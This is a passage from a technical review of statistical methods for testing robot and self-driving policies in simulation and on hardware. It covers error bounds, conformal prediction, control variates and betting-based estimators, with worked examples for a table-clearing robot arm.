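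| | Failed on the real car | Passed on the real car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty, selected | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Low uncertainty, skipped | 4 | 40 | 44 |

A random choice of 42 configurations would have found about 12 of the 25 failures instead of 21, so the signal was clearly useful. The researchers report only 5% missed failures, but that is 4 out of all 86 configurations. The four are 16% of the 25 real failures, and in each of them the car left the track permanently. Among the 44 skipped configurations, 9% failed, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 22%. That may be acceptable for deciding what to test first, but it would be weak evidence that the skipped configurations are safe.

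The researchers also tried the car's sideways position as a signal and found it ineffective. They compared the signals on the same physical results, so they may slightly overestimate how well the best one works. Their estimate of the time saved, about 13 hours, also looks too high, since 44 tests at their stated average of five minutes each take less than four hours.

### Simulation, mixed reality and the real vehicle

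In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) again used the Donkey Car, but avoided the problem of separate training by using the same two driving systems in every setting. One steers with a neural network trained on real camera images, and the other detects obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them.

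The study added two settings between simulation and reality. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car drives but receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the real car uses its own sensors, and software inserts virtual objects into their data. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Course and driving system | Real car | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
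|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy obstacles, camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy obstacles, depth sensor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles, camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles, depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

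No row has failures both in simulation and on the real car, although the overall failure rates are similar, at 5 of 29 runs in simulation and 7 of 29 on the car. A tester who reran only the simulated failures on the car would have repeated the hard course with the camera system, seen no failures and concluded that the simulator was too pessimistic. The tester would have missed all seven real failures.

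To find the cause of the depth-sensor failures, the researchers gave the path planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real car, so the failures came from obstacle detection, which the simulated sensor had made too easy. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing corrected most of the errors in how the car moved, but the camera system still failed in all five hard runs because the images remained artificial.

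Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, but the counts are small, and only the difference between 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 is convincing by itself. A physical car still has to drive every run, but crashing into a virtual obstacle does no harm. A developer could test the table-clearing arm the same way by inserting a virtual wine glass or hand into its camera images while the real arm moves over an empty table. This would show whether the arm reaches the glass, but not how hard the arm would hit it.

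For robot arms, most recent evidence concerns whether conditions that cause failures in simulation also cause them on hardware, not whether individual failures recur. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) found that mirrors near the workspace made policies fail in simulation, then repeated the test with a real Franka arm on four tasks. Success for π0.5 fell from 77.5% without a mirror to 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% with a mirrored tabletop. A second policy, FastWAM, fell from 60% to 30% and 10%. Each figure comes from 40 trials, with the same starting layouts in all three conditions. This is good evidence that the weakness found in simulation is real. The figures don't show which layouts would fail, or whether the robot did anything dangerous when it failed.

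### Choosing which simulated passes to test physically

Suppose the developer of the table-clearing robot has simulated 5,000 layouts, found violations in 100 of them, and has time to test 40 layouts on the robot. The following procedure combines the methods above, though the split between groups is a judgement rather than an established rule.

1. **Set aside layouts that are too dangerous to stage**, even with plastic cups and a dummy hand, and record how many there are. They are likely to be among the worst, so the physical results will not represent them.
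2. **Draw 16 layouts at random from the remaining simulated passes.** Only this group gives a fair estimate of how often a pass fails on hardware. It is a rough one, because even if all 16 are safe, up to 17% of the passes could still fail (the 95% upper bound).
3. **Choose another 16 passes that seem most likely to fail.** Four could have the smallest simulated margins and four the settings closest to those of simulated failures. *ROBOGATE* (2026) offers a way to find the second kind, since it concentrates simulated tests on the boundary between success and failure. Four more could have the highest policy uncertainty. Many VLAs choose actions partly at random, so the spread of several actions sampled for the same image might serve as a measure, although the Donkey Car result doesn't establish that. The last four should depend on something the simulator models badly, such as a depth camera's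 view of glass, or give different results in different simulators. Uncertainty alone would miss many of these. A policy can be quite certain about pushing on a wheelchair that the simulator has fixed to the floor.
4. **Add eight simulated failures** to measure false alarms. They also keep the operator from assuming that every layout is safe.
5. **Run the 40 layouts in random order, three times each**, without telling the operator the simulated verdicts. Count a layout as failing if any of its three runs contains a violation, and apply the same rule to three simulated runs. The bound in step 2 depends on the number of layouts, so the repeats don't make it tighter.
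6. **Rebuild every missed failure in the simulator**, using the measured positions of the objects, and run it many times. If the violation appears, the simulator can produce it, and the original run missed it through chance or a small difference in setup. If it never appears, the simulator probably lacks something, and other passes that depend on the same thing need physical tests too.
7. **Compare the two groups of passes.** If the targeted layouts fail no more often than the random ones, the signals are not working for this robot, and the next round should use more random layouts. That round also needs new layouts if the developer has corrected the simulator, because the corrections were designed to fit the old ones.

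## Bounding the difference between simulated and real runs

Repeating a simulated pass on the real robot shows both whether the robot passes and how far off the simulator was. If the simulated arm kept 20 centimetres from the diner and the real arm kept 16, both runs passed, but the simulator overstated the clearance by 4 centimetres. A developer who knows how large this error can get can require a simulated clearance larger than the error, without needing a correlation between simulated and real results. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* calls on researchers to make the reality gap part of the safety argument, and an error bound is one way to do so.

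### Carrying a margin from simulation to hardware

As before, let $S$ be the smallest distance between the arm and the diner in a simulated run, $R$ the same distance in the matched physical run, and $E = S - R$ the simulator's error. Suppose the error is never more than $e$. Then

$$R = S - E \ge S - e,$$

so if $S > e$, the real arm does not touch the diner. Only optimistic errors count. Where the simulator understates the clearance, $E$ is negative and the inequality still holds.

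For a quantity with an upper limit, such as force, the dangerous error is the amount by which the real value exceeds the simulated one. Errors in force probably grow with the force, so it may work better to bound the ratio of real to simulated force than the difference. If the real peak is never more than 1.8 times the simulated peak (an invented figure), a simulated peak below about 78 N means the real peak is below the 140 N limit for a trapped hand.

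More runs pass only if the simulator's errors become more consistent. Correcting a constant error doesn't change which runs pass. For example, if the simulator always overstates clearance by 4 centimetres, subtracting 4 centimetres lowers $S$ and $e$ equally.

### Estimating the bound from matched trials

No finite number of trials reveals the largest possible error, so developers have to settle for a bound that holds in most runs. Suppose they run $N$ independent matched pairs, with conditions drawn at random from those of the intended use, and take the largest observed error as $e$. Let $q$ be the error that a share $s$ of all runs exceed. The largest observed error falls below $q$ only if all $N$ errors do, which has probability $(1-s)^N$. With confidence

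$$1 - (1-s)^N,$$

therefore, at most a share $s$ of future runs have an error above $e$. (The zero-failure bound for violations has the same form.)

| Share of future runs with a larger error | Pairs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Suppose the developer of the table-clearing robot draws 59 table layouts at random and runs each once in simulation and once on the arm, with a dummy as the diner. The results might look like this:

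| Layout | Simulated clearance (m) | Real clearance (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Other 56 | 0.09 to 0.35 | 0.06 to 0.33 | At most 0.05 |

The bound is 0.07 metres. If a new layout from the same source has a simulated clearance of 0.12 metres, the real clearance should be at least 0.05. A layout with a simulated clearance of 0.05 metres fails, because the real arm might touch the diner.

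The developer then simulates 3,000 more layouts, and the clearance is above 0.07 metres in all of them. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem for combining the two results. If the simulated clearance is at least $c$ in all but a share $\alpha$ of runs, and the error is at most $e$ in all but a share $s$, then the real clearance is at least $c - e$ in all but a share $\alpha + s$. Here $\alpha$ is about 0.1% and $s$ is 5%, so the real arm touches the diner in at most 5.1% of runs. The confidence in this result is at least 90%, because each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong.

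The arm never touched the dummy in the 59 physical runs, which by itself limits the contact rate to 5% with 95% confidence. The 3,000 simulated runs do not strengthen that claim for the same policy and conditions. An error bound is useful for predicting what will happen in individual layouts, and it can be reused with a new policy if the developer has grounds to think that the simulator's errors will stay the same.

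Qin and colleagues estimate the bound by conformal prediction, which sets an error allowance by ranking past errors. For $k$ pairs, the allowance is the error at position $\lceil (k+1)(1-s) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. With $s$ at 5%, 19 pairs are enough, and the allowance is the largest of the 19 errors. The method needs fewer pairs than the table above because its guarantee is weaker. The next run stays within the allowance with 95% probability, but only on average over all the sets of 19 pairs that a developer might have drawn. There is a 38% chance of drawing a set for which more than 5% of future runs exceed the allowance. A safety case about one robot rests on one set of pairs, so 59 pairs would be more suitable.

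### Rules about a whole run

Many requirements concern the order and timing of events, not just clearance. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) defines a number for these requirements, called robustness. It is positive if a run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run breaks it, and its size gives a distance by which the whole run can shift without changing that result. To calculate it, one replaces each condition in the requirement with its margin, each "and" or "always" with a minimum, and each "or" or "eventually" with a maximum.

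Suppose the robot may lift a glass more than 5 centimetres above the table only when the glass is over a tray. If $d_t$ is how far inside the tray's edge the glass is at time $t$ (negative if outside) and $h_t$ is its height, both in metres, then

$$\rho = \min_t \, \max(d_t,\; 0.05 - h_t).$$

If at the worst moment the simulated glass is 20 centimetres up and 3 centimetres inside the edge, the robustness is 3 centimetres. The real run satisfies the rule as long as the real glass stays within 3 centimetres of the simulated one throughout. Testers can use robustness instead of clearance in the bound from matched trials, provided they can measure on hardware the quantities each condition depends on. They need these measurements because a monitor that outputs only "closed" or "not closed" gives no margin.

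Requiring a simulated and a real run to be close at every instant is often too strict, because a real arm may follow the right path a fraction of a second late. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore allow errors in time as well as in space. Two runs are $(\tau, \varepsilon)$-close if every point of either run lies within $\varepsilon$ of some point of the other less than $\tau$ seconds earlier or later. Conformance testing then searches for a starting condition and a series of commands for which a model and its implementation are not close. Such a case gives the engineer something to debug, but failing to find one in a limited time is only weak evidence that the two are always close.

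The allowance for time is harmless near a fixed obstacle, because a late arm still follows nearly the same path, but a person may have moved in the meantime. If the diner's hand moves at up to $v$ metres per second, the simulated clearance has to exceed $\varepsilon + v\tau$. With a hand speed of 2 metres per second and a delay of 0.1 seconds, $v\tau$ alone is 20 centimetres.

Abbas and colleagues give two main reasons for comparing trajectories instead of checking the requirement directly on the real system: engineers can't always observe enough of the real system to check it, and nobody writes down every requirement. If the real arm moves almost exactly as the simulated one did, it should also share the good behaviour that nobody thought to specify. A related paper, *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014), gives rules for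 rewriting a requirement that a model satisfies into a different one that the system derived from the model is sure to satisfy.

### When chance changes the run

All of this assumes that a simulated run has one physical counterpart, but chance can make single runs of even a perfect simulator differ from the robot's. Qin and colleagues prove this with two systems that have identical distributions but whose individual runs can be arbitrarily far apart.

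Suppose the real clearance from a given layout varies evenly between 5 and 25 centimetres, and the simulator reproduces this variation exactly. If simulated and real runs are paired at random, the simulated clearance exceeds the real one by more than 13.7 centimetres in 5% of pairs. A developer who wants a margin that covers 95% of pairs therefore has to require a simulated clearance of at least 13.7 centimetres. About 43% of the simulated runs fail this requirement, although the arm never comes within 5 centimetres of anyone.

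*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) avoids the problem by comparing the probability that each system satisfies a requirement, rather than comparing individual runs. Qin and colleagues object that these probabilities can be nearly equal even when the systems behave completely differently.

A compromise is to simulate each layout 20 times and compare the lowest of the 20 clearances with the clearance in a single physical run. If the simulator is perfect, each of the 21 clearances is equally likely to be the lowest, so the real one is lowest only 4.8% of the time. Chance alone therefore adds almost nothing to the margin required for 95% coverage. In this example, the lowest simulated clearance would usually be about 6 centimetres, and the layout would pass. This method uses more computing time but no more physical runs.

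### Reusing the bound for new controllers

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), Akella, Ubellacker and Ames measured the simulator's error over short movements so that they could apply the result to any controller. They used small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a testbed at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged robot. Their simulator treats each robot as a point that can drive forward and turn.

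They sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its state a moment later with the model's prediction. For the wheeled robots, the largest of 600 errors was 0.198, which gives 95% confidence that the error stays within that size for 99.5% of such movements. For the four-legged robot, they took 100 samples, which gives the same confidence for 97% of movements. They then added a random error, no larger than the measured one, to every step of the simulation and looked for controllers that still reached the goal without hitting obstacles in at least 99% of simulated runs. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one.

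Once the short movements are done, the procedure lets a developer test any number of controllers without further physical trials. The hardware results are consistent with it but are only modest evidence. Without the simulator, 40 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 7%, and 10 successes show only that it is below 26%.

The 99.5% figure for short movements also can't be applied directly to whole runs. If a simulated run lasts 200 steps and each step independently has a 0.5% chance of an error above the bound, only about 37% of runs stay within the bound throughout. An error above the bound need not cause a collision. To guarantee that at least 95% of runs stay within the bound at all 200 steps, without assuming independence, the developer would need about 12,000 samples instead of 600.

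Testing with random errors may also understate how far a real run can drift from the simulated one. A worn wheel produces errors in the same direction at every step. If each error is 1 millimetre, they add up to 20 centimetres after 200 steps, while random errors of up to 1 millimetre either way typically add up to less than 1 centimetre.

The figure of 0.198 has no unit because it combines errors in position and heading. At the speeds and step length used, a wheeled robot moves less than 7 millimetres per step, so most of the 0.198 is probably heading error. A developer cannot compare this figure with a clearance in metres, and should bound the position and heading errors separately.

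Other researchers let the bound vary with the robot's state and command, so that a large error at high speed doesn't inflate the margin for slow movements. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, tested a controller designed with an earlier bound of this kind, which ignored randomness. The robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from a single starting position in Gazebo, a robot simulator. Their new method accounts for randomness, but it bounds the average error, so individual runs can deviate further. It also compares a mathematical model with a simulator, not a simulator with a robot. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) makes the same kind of comparison and states that its result carries over to the real world if the simulator closely resembles it, which is what a developer needs to establish.

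#### Training with a margin

*SPiDR* (2025) builds a safety margin into training and reports safe transfer on two physical robot tasks. It trains a policy in many randomised versions of a simulator and adds a penalty where their predictions differ, so the policy learns to avoid situations that the simulator predicts poorly. Differences between versions are only a proxy for differences between the simulator and the real robot. If every version models the wheelchair as fixed to the floor, as Miller and colleagues' simulator did, they will all predict that pushing it is safe.

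*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) derives a bound of the same form as the one for clearance. Under its assumptions, the expected safety cost on the robot is at most the training limit plus a constant times the error in estimating the real environment. This limits only the average cost, so a robot could satisfy this bound and still hit someone hard once in a thousand runs.

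*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives an upper bound on a new policy's expected cost on the real system that holds however inaccurate the simulator is. The method requires an older policy that already works safely on that system. Before the new policy runs there, the method takes recorded runs of the old one and gives more weight to those whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to choose. It then calculates the bound from the weighted costs. If the simulator is poor, the method needs more real data.

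The new policy has to stay close to the old one. If it is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to choose each of 50 successive actions in a run, that run's weight is about 9,100, and a few runs dominate the estimate. The method therefore suits gradual updates to a working robot better than a first deployment. It also bounds only the average cost.

### New conditions

The 59 pairs support claims only about the same policy under conditions drawn in the same way. In Peng and colleagues' Clutter tasks, for example, the matched runs in the unchanged scene could not have predicted how many violations the robot would commit once the objects were recoloured or moved. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found that the measured gap for a walking robot differed between environments.

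A developer can allow for a limited change in conditions. If at most 3% of future runs come from conditions outside the tested range, and at most 2% of the others exceed the bound, then at most 5% exceed it overall. This takes 149 pairs instead of 59. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a more general version that enlarges the error allowance to cover a shift of a stated size. In a test with an 80% coverage target, only the enlarged allowance reached it. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the method to rules about space as well as time. Both methods predict the rest of a run while it is under way, but the calculation is the same if a simulated run supplies the prediction. The developer still has to justify the stated size of the shift, and the original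 pairs contain no information about it.

Selecting layouts by their simulated clearance can also raise the share whose error exceeds the bound. Up to 5% of all layouts can have an error above the bound, and these may be concentrated among the layouts that pass in simulation, because an optimistic error makes a pass more likely. If 90% of layouts pass, at most 5.6% of the passes can have an error above the bound, but if only 10% pass, up to half can.

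### Contact and oversized bounds

Small differences can grow suddenly when objects touch. If a real arm brushes a glass slightly higher than the simulated arm did, it may knock the glass over instead of making it wobble. Abbas and colleagues compare two runs only at points where both have made the same number of jumps, or sudden changes of mode. If contact counts as a jump, a run in which the arm touches the glass can't be close to one in which it misses, however large the tolerance.

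This makes the largest observed error unreliable for anything that happens after contact. Suppose the simulator is off by at most 5 degrees of tilt in 98% of runs, but in the other 2% the glass stays up in simulation and falls over in reality. There is a 30% chance that none of the 59 pairs includes such a fall. The bound is then at most 5 degrees, which is valid for 95% of runs but not for those in which the glass falls. If one of the pairs includes a fall, the bound is close to 90 degrees and every simulated run fails.

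It is better to apply the bound to the distance between the arm and the glass before contact, and to treat any simulated distance below $e$ as a possible collision. This doesn't work for objects that the robot has to touch, so whether a gripped glass slips should be assessed with violation rates instead.

Clearance bounds can become too large as well. If $e$ is 15 centimetres and the arm has to reach within 10 centimetres of a diner to pick up a plate, every run fails. The developer can then slow the arm near people, which should shrink the errors, or estimate separate bounds for slow and fast movements, with 59 pairs for each. The developer can discard the largest error as an outlier only if they can show that the measurement was faulty.

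### Choosing between a bound and a correlation

A bound can be estimated for one policy, whereas a correlation requires several policies that differ in how safe they are. A bound also works when no violations occur in simulation or in reality, because clearances still vary. If five careful policies all keep about 20 centimetres from the diner and the simulated clearances are off by up to 2 centimetres in either direction, the correlation between simulated and real clearances may be close to zero, but the bound is small enough to support a claim that none of the policies touches the diner.

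For choosing between policies, a correlation or ranking measure is usually more useful than a bound on the difference, because a simulator can make large, variable errors in single runs and still put the policies' averages in the right order. Correlations and rankings also work with yes-or-no verdicts, such as those of Peng and colleagues' operator, which can't be used to calculate a margin. A developer with a limited budget could rank the candidates in simulation, check the ranking with a few physical runs of each, and run the 59 matched pairs on the policy that will go into the canteen.

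## Estimating real failure rates from few physical and many simulated runs

A bound on the simulator's error helps a developer judge individual table layouts, but a canteen operator may also want to know how often the robot will drop or hit something. To estimate that rate, a developer can use a few physical rollouts to remove the simulator's bias and many simulated ones to reduce random error.

### Correcting the simulated rate with matched trials

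Suppose the developer draws 200 table layouts at random from those expected in use and runs each once in simulation and once on the arm. The arm drops something in 12 of the simulated runs (6%) and 20 of the physical ones (10%). The developer then simulates 10,000 more layouts from the same source and finds drops in 5% of them. The combined estimate is the drop rate in the large simulated set plus the difference between the physical and simulated rates in the matched trials, which gives 5% + (10% − 6%) = 9%.

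Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the simulated and physical verdicts in matched trial $i$ (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), with $n$ matched trials, and let $x'_j$ be the verdicts in $N$ additional simulated rollouts. The estimator is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i).$$

On average, the first term equals the simulator's violation rate $V_s$ and the second equals $V_r - V_s$, so their sum equals the robot's rate $V_r$. If the simulator misses half of all drops, the first term is too low, and the second term makes up the difference on average.

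The estimate is below the observed 10% because the 200 matched layouts were probably a little harder than usual. The simulated robot dropped things in 6% of them, compared with 5% in the large set. If layouts hard in simulation also tend to be hard on the real robot, it makes sense to adjust the physical rate downwards.

The bias cancels however poor the simulator is, provided the matched and additional layouts come from the same source and the policy and simulator stay the same. In Peng and colleagues' shifted Clutter scenes, where the simulated runs had no violations, the formula gives 0 + (59% − 0) = 59%, which is just the physical rate. The simulator doesn't make the estimate worse here, but it also doesn't reduce the number of physical rollouts needed.

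### How the saving depends on correlation

The estimator works better if the developer can scale the correction by a coefficient $\beta$:

$$\hat{V}_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i - \beta\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j x'_j\right).$$

Statisticians call this the method of control variates. The bracket is zero on average, so any fixed $\beta$ leaves the estimate unbiased, and $\beta = 1$ gives the plain version above. Write $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ for the standard deviations of the simulated and physical verdicts, and $r$ for their correlation across matched rollouts. With unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate is

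$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_y^2 - 2\beta r\,\sigma_x\sigma_y + \beta^2\sigma_x^2\right).$$

The variance of the estimate is smallest at $\beta = r\sigma_y/\sigma_x$, where it equals $(1-r^2)\,\sigma_y^2/n$. This is $1-r^2$ times the variance from physical rollouts alone, which is $\sigma_y^2/n$. With the plain difference ($\beta = 1$), the factor is $2(1-r)$ if simulated and physical verdicts vary equally.

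| Correlation $r$ | Variance factor, best $\beta$ | Variance factor, plain difference | Physical rollouts that 100 matched trials can replace, best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.82 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 526 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the developer needs about a fifth as many physical rollouts as it would without the simulator. At 0.09, the simulator saves almost no rollouts, and the plain difference nearly doubles the variance because it adds the simulator's noise to the robot's.

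In the example with 200 layouts, suppose 11 of the 20 physical drops also occurred in simulation. The correlation is then 0.69, the best $\beta$ is about 0.87, and the estimate is 9.1%. Its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the physical rollouts alone. The 200 matched trials therefore give about the same precision as 370 physical trials without simulation.

This $r$ is the correlation across single rollouts of one policy, whereas most studies report the correlation between policy averages. For yes-or-no verdicts, $r$ is the phi coefficient. A simulator that gets every policy's violation rate right but places the violations in the wrong layouts would therefore not reduce the number of physical runs needed. The 0.09 that Peng and colleagues found for violations can't be used in the formula because it is a correlation across cells.

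Chance also limits the correlation between single rollouts. Suppose one layout in five gives a 50% chance of a violation and the others are always safe. Even if the simulator is perfect, the results of running it once per layout have a correlation of only 0.44 with the robot's results, which reduces the variance by 20%. If the developer runs each layout many times in simulation and uses the average, the correlation rises to 0.67 and the reduction to 44%, without any extra physical rollouts.

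### Sim2Val on real driving data

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied control variates to self-driving cars. Their simulator reconstructs recorded drives and renders what the cameras would see if the car left its original path. They matched real drives with simulated ones under the same driving policy and measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed, on average, from the centre of the lane.

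| Scene and measure | Matched drives | Additional simulated drives | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, closest distance | 138 | 781 | 82.9% |
| Intersections, centreline deviation | 138 | 781 | 81.7% |
| Curves, closest distance | 75 | 423 | 69.5% |
| Curves, centreline deviation | 75 | 423 | 74.3% |

For closest distance at intersections, a developer using real drives alone would need 807 of them to match the precision of the 138 matched ones. The correlation was 0.995, so unlimited simulation would have reduced the variance by 99%. With a limited number of additional simulated rollouts, the variance factor is

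$$1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,r^2,$$

and with 781 additional drives for 138 matched ones, even a perfect simulator could not have reduced the variance by more than 85%.

These results show how much physical testing a developer can avoid when the simulator closely matches the real run. But they concern averages, and an average closest distance doesn't show how often the car comes dangerously close to another vehicle. Luo and colleagues say their method may miss safety-critical concerns because it estimates only average performance.

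Another test used a four-legged robot that had to follow commanded speeds, with 200 matched trials and 400 additional simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and physical errors was only 0.07, so adding the simulated trials reduced the variance of the estimate by just 0.3%. A model was then trained on 50 of the matched trials to predict the physical error from the simulated error and the command. On the remaining matched trials, the correlation between its predictions and the physical errors was 0.62.

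Luo and colleagues report that testing without simulation would take 38% more physical tests, because 145 matched trials could replace 200 physical ones. But training the model took another 50 trials, which brings the total to 195. The variance they report fell by only about 6%. Training such a model is more worthwhile when the data come from elsewhere. In another of their experiments, data from other types of road scene improved the predictions without using any matched trials.

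### SureSim and intervals that hold for small samples

An estimate also needs a confidence interval, and an interval formula that is accurate for thousands of trials can fail for 60. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, which gives intervals that are valid for any number of trials. SureSim uses prediction-powered inference, a general method for correcting many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) applied the method to several scientific datasets, and in every case the interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

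SureSim uses the plain difference between physical and simulated scores. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the differences lie between −1 and 1. This range lets Badithela and colleagues calculate an interval without assuming a normal distribution. They tested the method with two policies on a Franka arm, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. One policy was trained to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The other, π0, had to put objects into a box. The score gave partial credit for a grasp.

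To raise the correlation, the researchers used the same random seed in simulation and on hardware. They also ran each simulated trial from 20 positions within a 2-centimetre square around the real position and averaged the scores. Each comparison used 60 matched evaluations and 700 to 2,100 additional simulated ones.

| Policy | Correlation | Variance of physical scores | Variance of differences | Physical trials saved |
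|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

A correlation of 0.70 would ideally save about half of the physical trials. The actual saving was about a quarter, probably because a guarantee that holds for small samples requires wider intervals.

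The third case resembles testing a robot that is nearly ready for use. The average physical score was 0.98, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict, and the differences varied twice as much as the physical scores did. Simulation may therefore save the fewest physical runs when the robot already performs well.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to meet the condition that all layouts come from the same source. The additional simulated objects came from a separate library. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the matched objects but 0.77 on the library objects, so the correction moves the estimate from the physical average of 0.825 to about 0.78. That is reasonable if the library represents the objects the robot will meet, but it biases the estimate if the 120 real objects are the representative set. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a later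 protocol for testing robot arms, avoids the problem by drawing all the test environments first and then randomly choosing which to run on hardware.

Control variates are riskier with small samples because the developer has to estimate $\beta$ and the variance from the same few matched trials. In tests on artificial data with a known average, Badithela and colleagues found that at some confidence levels the intervals missed the true value too often as the number of simulated results grew. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measured a similar effect when the same data were used to fit a prediction model and then to correct it. When only 10% of 500 cases had reliable measurements, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. Fitting the model on one part of the data and correcting it on another largely solved the problem. *Power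 Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its sample-size formulas, which rely on a normal approximation, become noticeably inaccurate below 20 reliable measurements.

### Betting on the next physical result

Chen, Mahboob and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, propose a method that needs no matched trials. Before each physical trial, a collection of simulators predicts whether the next score will be above or below the current estimate, and the method places a stake on that prediction. With $\tau$ for the current estimate, $m$ and $v$ for the mean and variance the simulators predict, and $\kappa$ for a caution setting between 0 and 1, the stake is

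$$b = \min\left(1,\; \kappa\,\frac{|m-\tau|}{v}\right).$$

The new estimate is the average of the physical scores so far, with each score weighted by its stake. If every stake is 1, this is the ordinary average. Simulators whose predictions fit the physical scores are given more weight in setting later stakes.

With this method, Chen and colleagues accept some of the simulator's bias in exchange for lower variance, whereas control variates remove that bias. Stakes shrink as the estimate approaches the simulators' prediction, so if all the simulators are wrong in the same way, the estimate can settle near the wrong value.

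The researchers tested the method on a low-cost arm that had to move a bucket about 10 centimetres, and used motion capture to measure how far the bucket ended up from the target. They treated the average error over 119 trials as the true value and applied each method to 90 overlapping windows of 30 trials. Most versions were more accurate than the ordinary average, even though the "simulators" were probability distributions with no model of the arm. A deliberately skewed collection of these distributions did not help. The overlapping windows all come from the same 119 trials that define the true value, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments.

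The researchers also tested the method on artificial distributions and on a walking humanoid, with one MuJoCo simulation standing in for reality. On the artificial distributions, the practical version had a smaller error than the ordinary average in about 60–80% of comparisons. The supplement to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* compares the method with the researchers' own reconstruction of SureSim on the humanoid. With 30 matched trials, SureSim did worse than the ordinary average when it had 20 additional simulated trials, and about as well as the betting method when it had 3,200.

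The method offers little for rare yes-or-no violations. Suppose every simulator predicts a violation rate of 1%, the caution setting is 1, and there are 30 physical rollouts. After the first rollout, the current estimate is either zero or at least one in 30. The formula gives a full stake in both cases, so the result is the ordinary average.

A follow-up, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026), adds an interval that remains valid even if the simulators are useless. For each candidate value $\mu_0$ of the true average, the method starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by $1 + \lambda_t(y_t - \mu_0)$ after each physical score $y_t$. It uses the simulators to set the stake $\lambda_t$ before each trial. If $\mu_0$ is correct, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every candidate whose wealth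 is still below 20. Good simulators make the interval narrower, and the developer can stop testing at any point without invalidating it.

### When violations are rare

If the true violation rate is 1%, 30 physical rollouts have a 74% chance of containing no violation. The table gives the numbers for other rates. The time estimates assume six minutes per rollout, roughly the pace of Kadian and colleagues' 405 physical runs.

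| True violation rate | Chance of seeing none in 30 rollouts | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 74% | 299 | 30 hours |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 | 300 hours |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 29,956 | 3,000 hours |

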